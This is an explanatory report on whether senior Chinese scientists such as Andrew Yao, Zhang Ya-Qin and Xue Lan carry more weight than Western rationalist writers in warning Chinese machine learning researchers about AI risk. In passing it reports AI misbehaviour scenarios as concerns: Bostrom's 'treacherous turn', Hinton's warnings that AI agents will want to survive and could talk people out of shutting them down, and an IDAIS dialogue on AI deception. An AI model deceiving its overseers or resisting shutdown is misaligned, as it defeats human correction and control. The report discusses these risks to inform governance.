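# Chinese Senior Scientists as Messengers about AI Risk to Chinese Machine Learning Researchers

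## Who are these scientists, and why might Chinese researchers listen to them?

Since about 2020, and more often since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, several senior figures in Chinese science and technology policy have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The best known are Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing; Zhang Ya-Qin, an engineer and former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu; and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who advises the central government. All three are professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing and have signed joint warnings with Western scientists.

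Similar warnings had circulated in English for years, many of them from writers in the LessWrong and effective altruism communities who worked outside academic machine learning. People often assume that those writers had little standing in China, and that senior Chinese scientists could persuade people who would never have accepted the argument from a foreign blog. This assumption raises the more general question of whether it matters who tells a machine learning researcher that AI may be dangerous.

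The assumption relies on what psychologists call a messenger effect, the difference that the speaker's identity makes to whether an audience accepts the same message. Holding the message fixed is hard. Suppose a researcher in Beijing dismisses an English essay on superintelligence in 2016 but agrees with a lecture by Yao in 2024. The speaker has changed, but so have the language, the setting, the examples and, above all, the technology. A clean test would show comparable readers the same text under different names.

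Experiments on other subjects give mixed evidence on whether the messenger matters. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some people saw a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing political party. They corrected their beliefs less and pushed back more than people who hadn't seen it, though the chatbot, which was instructed to stay truthful, still persuaded them to some degree. *Exploring the Role of Messenger Effects and Feedback Frames*, a study of how people choose energy-efficient technologies, found no messenger effect, but a financial argument worked better than an environmental one. The study suggests that people pay less attention to who is talking when they make large purchases because they think hard about them.

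If that explanation is right, famous messengers may struggle to convince machine learning researchers of claims about their own field. But a messenger could still get them to look at an argument in the first place. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned. The causation could run either way, since people who are already worried probably read more about the subject. Still, a respected scientist could change minds just by making the subject seem worth reading about.

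### The risk in question, and a word with two meanings

The warnings concern frontier AI risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems through misuse or loss of control. Misuse would include a terrorist group using a model to develop a pathogen. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The term excludes other real problems, such as biased hiring software and leaked personal data.

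In Chinese the boundary is harder to see, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". China's first two sets of AI rules, on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022, called for *anquan* evaluations of providers' algorithms. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that regulators wanted to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. An English-speaking specialist who read the term as "AI safety evaluations" would instead imagine tests of whether a model can help build a weapon or resist being switched off. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

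In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that ideological control and regime security are central to what Beijing means by AI safety (*anquan*). A Chinese engineer who works on *anquan* may therefore be filtering political content. Because of this ambiguity, a rise in the number of papers or speeches about *anquan* is weak evidence, on its own, that anyone has come to fear losing control of AI. Yao and Xue's views on this point are clearer, because both co-authored an English-language article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

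### Andrew Yao

Yao built his scientific reputation in the United States. According to the Kyoto Prize's profile, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, he was born in Shanghai in 1946 and moved to Hong Kong and then Taiwan before earning a physics doctorate at Harvard in 1972. He says he then came across computer science by chance, and he earned a second doctorate in it. He taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton between 1975 and 2004, and won the Turing Award in 2000 while at Princeton.

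Yao's reputation rests on the theory of computation, not machine learning. He worked on algorithms, communication complexity (how much information separate parties must exchange to compute something together) and secure multi-party computation (how they can do so while keeping their own data private). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Turing laureates with whom he has co-written and signed warnings, won their prizes for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. A sceptical researcher could fairly object that Yao's theoretical work gives him no special insight into what a language model will do.

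A stronger reason for researchers to listen to Yao is that he taught many of the people they admire. In 2005, a year after moving to Tsinghua, he founded an undergraduate computer science programme known as the Yao Class. According to Tsinghua University's *About Yao Class*, he designed the curriculum himself, drawing on his experience teaching at MIT, Stanford and Princeton. Lecturers teach entirely in English, and AI is one of three specialised tracks. Every student spends time at a university abroad and works on a research project throughout the final year.

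*China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* (South China Morning Post, 2022) put the peak value of start-ups founded by Yao's former students at more than $12 billion. These included Megvii, an AI company, and Pony.ai, which develops self-driving cars. The article describes a network whose members advise one another's companies and pool money and staff. Hu Yuanming, who founded a computer graphics company, got advice from founders of Megvii and Pony.ai. Huang Zhiyi, a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong, told the paper that the experience had affected almost every aspect of his life and work.

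The Yao Class label still matters to people who build AI. *China's Genius Pipeline, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the Lab Financials Question* (2026), from the newsletter AI Proem, recounts how someone at the technology company Tencent announced the hiring of Yao Shunyu, a prominent researcher from OpenAI, and mentioned the Yao Class before OpenAI. It also cites a reader's comment on a Chinese article about the programme, which described its students as chosen ones on a track that ordinary people can't enter. The comment is admiring, but it also shows how few people have any personal tie to Andrew Yao, who never taught most Chinese machine learning researchers.

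The former students whom the South China Morning Post interviewed praised Yao's teaching, his decision to return to China and the opportunities the programme gave them. They did not mention AI risk. In May 2019 Yao himself said publicly that China should "take a step ahead of others" in AI by training talent and doing research. His students' gratitude may make them more willing to listen to him about AI risk, but it doesn't mean they will agree with him.

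Yao's political standing is just as visible. In June 2024 Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, answered a letter in which Yao had described his two decades at Tsinghua. According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Xi praised Yao's teaching and research and urged him to do more for the country's self-reliance in science and technology. The Chinese text of the reply, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), is two short paragraphs and a wish for good health. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence, so it isn't evidence that Xi approves of Yao's warnings about the technology. But Yao had been giving those warnings for some years and was known for them, and Xi was still willing to honour him publicly. Because political favour matters so much in China's system, that probably makes Yao a safer person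 to agree with.

Yao can also affect researchers without persuading them of anything. Since April 2024 he has led Tsinghua's new College of AI, and he told its undergraduates in *Message From Dean* (Yao, 2025) that the college aims to match MIT and Stanford. He is also chief editor of a high-school textbook on AI. A dean can help decide whom to hire and what students learn. If a young researcher at such a college takes up safety research because there is a post for it, the cause is Yao's authority as dean rather than the messenger effect.

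### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang comes from industry. Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists 16 years at Microsoft, where he was managing director of Microsoft Research Asia and chairman of Microsoft China. He was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019. The Committee of 100's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, adds that his responsibilities at Baidu included cloud computing, AI chips, self-driving cars and government relations. In 2020 he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

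He has published more than 500 papers, holds 60 US patents, and is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Much of this work was on digital video. His standing in AI seems to come more from having run large engineering organisations, and people who work in such organisations, or hope to, are the most likely to respect it.

Zhang's large stake in the technology is another advantage for him as a messenger. According to Tsinghua's profile, he sits on the boards of four public companies and chairs the alliance around Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving with more than 200 partners. Engineers often suspect that people who warn about AI dislike it or don't understand how products get built, but neither is true of Zhang. Established companies can profit from rules that burden newcomers, which might make a cynic doubt his motives, but his warnings also invite scrutiny of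 an industry in which he still holds several positions.

He and Yao were among the four scientists who started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). These meetings produced most of the joint statements with Western colleagues.

### Xue Lan

Xue is a different sort of authority, a policy scholar who does not build AI systems or publish on how to train them. SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a speaker's biography from a Singapore government conference site, lists a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. He taught at George Washington University, returned to China in 1996 and later spent a decade as dean of Tsinghua's school of public policy. He studies innovation policy, crisis management and global governance.

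He has extensive access to government. A University of Hong Kong biography for a 2026 conference lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance. In 2021, an advisory committee he chaired at the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a set of ethical norms, one of which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Sheehan treats this as the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. The norms were soft law from a single ministry and had little binding force, but Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative echoed their language two years later.

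Xue tends to discuss AI in terms of institutions. In a 2026 lecture that the newsletter Pekingnology translated as *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he compared today's language models to the engines of early cars, which changed society only once there were roads, driving licences, insurance and traffic laws. This comparison is more useful to an official deciding what to regulate than to a doctoral student deciding whether a model might deceive its overseers. The student also has no particular reason to defer to Xue on that technical question. Xue can tell researchers with some authority where government policy is heading, and those who depend on state funding have reason to care. But this gives them a reason to adjust their plans, not necessarily to change their minds about AI risk.

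### Why professors carry weight in Chinese policy

In the United States, technology executives dominate much of the public debate about AI policy. Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies instead, and officials consult them when developing policy.

Wang's blunter explanation is that the executives keep quiet because Chinese founders have seen what happens to those who seem too independent. The best-known case is Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, who largely vanished from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. If Wang is right, professors are influential partly because executives who might compete with them for officials' attention have learned to avoid speaking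 publicly.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as often the main conduits for policy ideas in China. They supply technical expertise and knowledge of foreign debates, and many advise senior party leaders. Tsinghua stands out because it combines the country's leading science and engineering departments with long-standing international ties and close links to government. It is also the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents China in dealings with other countries' AI safety institutes.

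The same arrangement limits what professors can say. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Wang adds that experts may advise within politically permitted boundaries but do not form independent centres of pressure. A Chinese professor's influence therefore depends a good deal on whether officials keep asking for advice, which is not true of an American executive's.

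### Officials and researchers are different audiences

All of this explains why a minister might listen to Yao, Zhang or Xue, but it does not establish that a machine learning researcher would. Writing on China's AI debate often treats standing with officials and standing with researchers as the same thing. Sheehan, for example, calls Yao perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and says that his word carries weight "in academic and policy circles". That is plausible for both circles, but the article's evidence is mostly about policy: advisory committees, party documents and summits. Singer and colleagues used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents to explain how a policy network formed, not to learn what people who train models believe.

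Officials and researchers have different reasons to trust a speaker. Most officials cannot check a claim about AI themselves, so they rely on titles, prizes and past service. Researchers can check at least part of it, or think they can, and are more likely to ask whether the speaker understands current systems. Few people in China are better placed than Xue to advise the government on AI, but his training gives him no special authority with machine learning researchers. Zhang's standing differs less between the two groups. Yao is the most credible with both, though his credibility with researchers rests on theoretical work outside machine learning and on a programme that only a small elite attended.

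Political honours might even count against a messenger. In the chatbot experiment, people discounted a source once they thought it served the other political side, and a researcher who thinks a professor's warning reflects official policy could react similarly. The honours could also help by making AI risk a safe subject to work on. Because the experiment involved party politics and a chatbot, it can't show which reaction is more common among Chinese researchers. Finding out would require asking them whom they trust about AI risk, or observing what they do after a warning, and comparing them with researchers who heard the same warning from someone else.

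## Did Western rationalist writers lack standing with Chinese researchers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, was arguing by the early 2000s that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason better and who came to call themselves rationalists. Many readers found it through his very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the case for a more academic audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, adopted the cause and funded much of the early research. The two communities overlapped heavily and had been arguing about the subject for years before Geoffrey Hinton began warning about it publicly in 2023.

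### The case from LessWrong itself

*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), posted on LessWrong in late April, is a blunt account of how these movements fared in China. It responded to Western optimists who took some new Chinese AI guidelines as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty limiting AI. Lao Mein, who wrote as a Chinese insider, thought these optimists didn't understand the country. According to the post, the Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationality and AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates and people living outside China. Most posts on those forums were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas.

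Lao Mein wrote that Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build an AI safety field, "and I see no field." Lao Mein counted only one significant AI safety organisation, the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, known in Chinese as Anyuan. Only one group was doing technical research on alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and its founder was paying for everything personally.

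In the post, Lao Mein puts much of the blame on altruism. Lao Mein had heard Chinese people say it was childishly naive of an American to go to college to change the world, and thought that any appeal to altruism would therefore fail. When commenters asked why anyone would object to doing good, Lao Mein replied that people who gave their labour away were admitting it wasn't worth much. In a sequel in May, *AI Safety in China* (2023), Lao Mein called effective altruism "a toxic brand" and guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. Lao Mein also complained that safety groups used "purity tests", hiring only people who promised never to work on making AI more capable, and said Chinese researchers found these tests repugnant.

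But Lao Mein didn't think the warning itself put people off. Coworkers who heard about AI risk found it interesting and said they might switch jobs if a company paid well for such work, then went back to their tasks. In Lao Mein's view, people in China didn't even find AI safety weird; they thought about it briefly and forgot it. Lao Mein therefore wanted AI safety separated from both movements, so that their reputation wouldn't hurt a topic people were willing to discuss.

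The posts are harsher on effective altruism than on rationalism. In the April comments, Lao Mein dismissed rationality as "extra baggage" and begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which Lao Mein thought Chinese readers would find excruciatingly embarrassing. By May, though, Lao Mein thought rationality was "more easily accepted" than effective altruism, but still not the best way to promote AI safety. So even this critic gives only partial support to the idea that rationalist writers in particular lacked standing.

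The replies were mixed. One commenter complained that the post made entirely empirical claims with almost no evidence, such as links to Chinese newspapers. Another, who hadn't lived in China since 2015, said the country was too big and diverse for a single "Chinese mindset" and knew many young people there who cared about equality and altruism. The Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had recently interviewed this commenter about AI safety. The interview drew more than 100,000 views on the messaging app WeChat and only positive comments, and a few readers got in touch to say they were interested.

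The interview is the closest thing to quantitative evidence in the exchange, but it's weak evidence about machine learning researchers because the magazine has a general readership and WeChat publishers can choose which comments to display. It also fits Lao Mein's view fairly well, since an interview about AI safety can appeal to people who would find effective altruism off-putting.

Other replies suggested that Western rationalist writers were not totally isolated from Chinese readers. One commenter said the Harry Potter story already had a Chinese translation with pretty good reviews. Another had written about extinction risk from AI in *Time* with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and said a Chinese academic newspaper then asked the two for an article on the subject. In that case, at least, a Chinese publication invited Western campaigners even though no senior Chinese scientist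 had vouched for them, but it seems to have noticed them because they had appeared in a famous American magazine.

A critic of the sequel blamed the lack of AI safety work in China almost entirely on the language barrier. On this view, Chinese audiences would be about as receptive as Western ones if somebody presented the arguments competently. A commenter who had taken a master's degree in data science at Tsinghua around 2020 remembered a mathematically strong department that was enthusiastic about graph networks and never mentioned AI safety, which is what one would expect if people there hadn't come across the arguments. Lao Mein, however, insisted that short, non-technical arguments weren't convincing, and that Beijing listened mostly to Chinese experts, among whom there was "no Chinese Eliezer Yudkowsky".

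All of this is testimony from a few people on an English-language forum, with no survey of Chinese researchers or other systematic data behind it. Lao Mein had worked only at smaller companies, had one semester of graduate study and wanted to enter the field, so had a limited view of what researchers at the leading laboratories thought. The commenters already read LessWrong, which makes them unusual in any country.

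The posts also don't show that Chinese researchers thought less of rationalist writers than American researchers did, or had heard less about them. Without that comparison, the posts can't establish that these writers had a special problem in China. One commenter suspected that most Americans would find Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story embarrassing too. Many Western machine learning researchers ignored the rationalists for years, and many AI experts in the 2025 survey were still unfamiliar with AI safety.

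### A movement that chose to stay quiet

Effective altruists also held back from addressing a wide Chinese audience. Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018) argued against broad outreach in Chinese. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese. He worried most that first impressions would be hard to change. The movement had already made mistakes in Britain and the United States that it couldn't undo, and in China a bad start could also lead to government censorship.

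Some of the difficulties Todd described were in translation. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, implied a lot of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" differed by one character from the title of a computer game. He suggested quoting Mozi, an ancient Chinese philosopher who wrote about concern for all people, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He wanted organisers to start with private conversations and build a community of around 100 people before writing anything for the public, and even then to test the material on people they knew.

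People in the movement seem to have listened to Todd. In *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that his caution had delayed most Chinese translation efforts "for many years". A later guide on the same forum, *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, still advised against broad outreach but welcomed careful translations. Todd later became more supportive of expansion, provided that a capable team of native speakers led it.

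A movement that kept quiet could easily be mistaken for one that failed. If hardly anyone addressed Chinese machine learning researchers in Chinese, their silence about Yudkowsky is weak evidence of what they would have thought of him. But Todd's reasons for caution resembled Lao Mein's complaints five years later, since both thought that the word "altruism" and the movement's foreignness would repel people. Some organisers have since tried to solve this with a fresh start. Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, a funding proposal by anonymous organisers, describes a version of the movement adapted to China. But its aim is to build a community of effective donors, so it doesn't show how researchers would respond.

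### Bostrom's ideas in a Chinese engineering journal

Bostrom's work did reach influential Chinese scientists. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) discussed how to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks. The paper came out of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project, and its seven authors included Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two senior computer scientists who advised the government on AI.

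The paper takes much of its framework from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, including the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops obeying once it is strong enough to get away with it. The paper translates the phrase literally, as 背叛转折, and reaches Bostrom's conclusion that good behaviour in early tests doesn't show that a system will be reliable later.

Liu and colleagues also adopted his four ways of giving an AI safe motives. Developers could write down rules or goals directly, limit the system's ambitions, start with an agent that already had good motives and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the AI would work out its own standards. The paper repeats objections to some of these. For example, a machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy, and an agent with good motives might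 lose them as it became more capable.

The bibliography lists Bostrom's book, published by Oxford University Press; *Life 3.0*, by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper by researchers at leading American institutions. It lists nothing by Yudkowsky or from LessWrong. But Bostrom's discussion of letting an AI work out its own standards draws on a proposal of Yudkowsky's, so some rationalist thinking reached a Chinese engineering journal through his book.

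It may not have gone much further. The authors remarked that Chinese academia and industry concentrated on developing AI and gave little attention to AGI safety. The journal's website has recorded almost 24,000 visits to the paper but no citations, although such counters often miss some. Scientists can also use Bostrom's categories to organise a report without agreeing with him about the danger.

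The movement also helped get other books translated into Chinese. According to *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, the growth of a group of people working on China and global problems supported translations of *The Precipice*, by the effective altruist philosopher Toby Ord, and *Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang both endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. Zhang was then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that runs one of China's largest AI research conferences. He also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a prominent conference. A Chinese student could have come across the argument through a textbook author and two of the country's leading AI figures, without learning that effective altruists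 had helped bring the book to China.

### Hinton in Shanghai

In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton spoke in Shanghai at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's most prominent AI gathering, apparently on his first visit to the country. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, reported that he used his keynote to warn that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. If Chinese audiences simply distrusted foreigners who talk about AI catastrophe, they should have received him coolly.

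Hinton was blunt with his hosts. Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that he compared advanced AI to a pet tiger, whose owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it. He also said that people wouldn't be able to shut down a superintelligent system, because it would talk them out of it. Chinese reporters linked the tiger comparison to an old saying about raising a tiger and inviting disaster. His remarks spread widely on Chinese social media, though Pandaily gives no figures. When he later joined a panel, the audience gave him a standing ovation. Pandaily, an English-language site that covers Chinese technology, drew much of this from Chinese press reports.

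Senior officials also met Hinton. He, Andrew Yao and two former American technology executives, Eric Schmidt of Google and Craig Mundie of Microsoft, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. Chen told them that AI was a strategic priority for the city's development, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and said at that meeting that AI must remain under human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The official summaries don't identify the specific risks discussed in either meeting.

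Yoshua Bengio and Russell were also prominent at the conference. In 2025, Bengio gave a keynote in the main forum and Russell sat on a panel there with Yao. In 2024, Bengio spoke at a safety forum that Concordia AI held during the conference, alongside Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao Wen and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed laboratory.

The audience may have applauded Hinton for reasons other than agreement. WAIC exists partly to show that the world's best scientists come to Shanghai, and a city that invites a Nobel laureate will treat him well whatever he says. Machine learning researchers also have reason to admire his work on neural networks, whatever they think about risk. The Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) records a public dialogue between him and Zhou Bowen in a session about advanced AI and basic science.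 A researcher could enjoy that conversation and still ignore Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger.

But the visit does rule out the simplest version of the claim, that any foreigner who gave this warning would become unwelcome in China. Hinton gave roughly the warning that rationalists had been giving for two decades, to a Chinese audience that included researchers and officials, and he remained welcome. That December, Zhao (2025) interviewed him for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, and Hinton repeated that an AI smarter than people might no longer need them.

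His fame doesn't seem to have settled the dispute that Lao Mein joined in 2023. In September 2026, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, said doomsday warnings felt "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. It suggested that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, which Hinton had told his Shanghai audience would fail. Two months later, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported a LessWrong writer's impression that Chinese AI companies had come to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. The same writer had argued in an earlier post that the Western approach to AI safety doesn't transfer to China.

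### Nationality, rank or association

Yudkowsky and Yao differ in nationality, credentials and ties to a movement, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. People who share some of these traits with each of them make more useful comparisons.

| Messenger | Chinese? | Eminent career? | University post? | Visible tie to the movements? | Reported reception in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
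| Chinese effective altruists | Yes | Mostly no | Varies | Yes | Lao Mein saw no field after five years |
| Bostrom | No | Yes, in philosophy | Yes, in 2021 | Not to someone who reads only the book | Senior scientists borrowed his framework |
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | No | An ovation and meetings with senior officials |
| Schmidt | No | Yes, in business | No | No | Met Shanghai's Party secretary with Hinton |

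Nationality does not seem to decide who has standing with Chinese researchers. Chinese effective altruists reportedly did badly and Hinton did well, though the first claim rests almost entirely on Lao Mein's word. Nationality may matter more when a foreigner asks China to do something. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers must come to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed a slowdown proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, as "fearmongering". Hinton asked for cooperation on safety research, which asked much less of his hosts. Both examples concern the government, and a doctoral student may not care whether a warning suits American interests.

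An eminent career seems to be enough to get a meeting with an official, since Schmidt got one without being a professor, but it may not persuade researchers. If they care more about academic rank, they should listen more to a little-known professor than to a famous executive or blogger. Bostrom's reception is consistent with that, because the Chinese authors cited him as they would any scholar published by a university press. His training in philosophy apparently didn't disqualify him, even though he had no record of building AI systems.

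Lao Mein favoured the explanation that these writers lacked standing because of their association with a movement. If that is right, a speaker should lose credibility when the audience learns of the connection. Bostrom and Tegmark both had close ties to people in these movements, and Chinese scientists still used their books, though they may not have known or cared about the ties. The explanation could still be right if only an obvious connection does harm, as when a recruiter asks a Chinese engineer to adopt a whole philosophy of life along with a view about AI.

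For researchers, academic credentials explain these cases better than nationality does, and an obvious tie to effective altruism probably hurts. This judgement rests on a handful of examples, none of which shows what a researcher came to believe. Yao and Hinton would make a better comparison, since both are Turing laureates with no visible tie to effective altruism or rationalism. The joint statements they have signed since 2023 have the same wording for both men, but they also carry both names, so a persuaded reader can't easily tell which signature made the difference.

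## What did Chinese scientists sign with Western colleagues?

Chinese scientists first signed two open letters from American nonprofits. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, signed both. Zhang Ya-Qin signed the statement on extinction.

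Americans had written both texts, so Chinese scientists could only sign them as written or decline. Yao, Zhang and Xue had more say over *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the article in *Science*, because they were among its 25 authors, along with Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell. The group posted a first version in October 2023, and the journal published the article in May 2024. They argued that companies were racing to build AI that pursues goals on its own, and that people might irreversibly lose control of it. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

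The same demand appears in the first statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which came out within days of the article's first version. All four people who convened the meeting also co-wrote the article. The article and the IDAIS statements are largely the work of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent expert judgments.

### How a closed meeting produces a statement

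Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, organised it with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and a British foundation. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the four scientists wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and help prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

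Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop that meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024, as FAR.AI explains in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Partners | Main subject |
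|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | AI risk in general |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace hotel | BAAI | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | Deception by AI |
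| London | April 2026 | Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Heide had also studied how to run such meetings. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) looked for good practice in comparable past events and in writing on track II diplomacy, in which people without official authority discuss issues that divide their governments. They saw safety dialogues as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. An IDAIS meeting is therefore a poor substitute for a survey of expert opinion, because its organisers already think the risks are serious and invite people in the hope of reducing them.

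The meetings last two to four days. In Venice, the first day covered early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification methods and international governance. These discussions became the basis of the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), an account from Zhang's institute. On the second day, the scientists presented the statement to policymakers and other guests, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. All four topics ended up in the final text, so whoever set the agenda had a good deal of influence over what the scientists signed.

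At the Beijing meeting, too, the scientists ended a day of discussion with a statement and then met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and the officials had reason to be polite to visiting Turing laureates.

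Supporters compare all this with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, tells the story. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet, and about thirty of them did so two years later in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. (Gardels also places the first IDAIS meeting at Bletchley Park. It was at Ditchley Park; Bletchley Park hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards.)

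Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice dialogue, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance. He argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to restrain companies and governments. That description fits Bengio better than Zhang, who sits on company boards, or the AI executives who signed in Beijing. Yao has less to gain commercially, but he never worked on neural networks. If Pugwash helped bring about treaties, it did so by influencing governments, so the comparison with Pugwash is little help in judging whether a dialogue of this kind changes other scientists' minds.

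### Oxford and Beijing: from a warning to red lines

The Oxford signatories believed that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They worried about misuse, because people could easily get around the safety filters on existing models and terrorists might soon use AI to help develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether. They thought even systems that did what their designers intended could weaken or destabilise existing institutions.

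The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They also asked for large data centres to be monitored, AI incidents to be tracked and frontier developers to be independently audited. If a system crossed a clearly defined red line, its operators would have to shut down it and every copy at once. The signatories also said that leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments should fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

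The Chinese text is slightly firmer than the English in one place. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems won't cross the red lines, whereas in Chinese they must (必须) prove this to get the regulators' approval (批准), which sounds more like a licence. The translators also kept the force of the main warning, translating "existential risk" as 生存性风险, a risk to survival, and applying it to all humanity.

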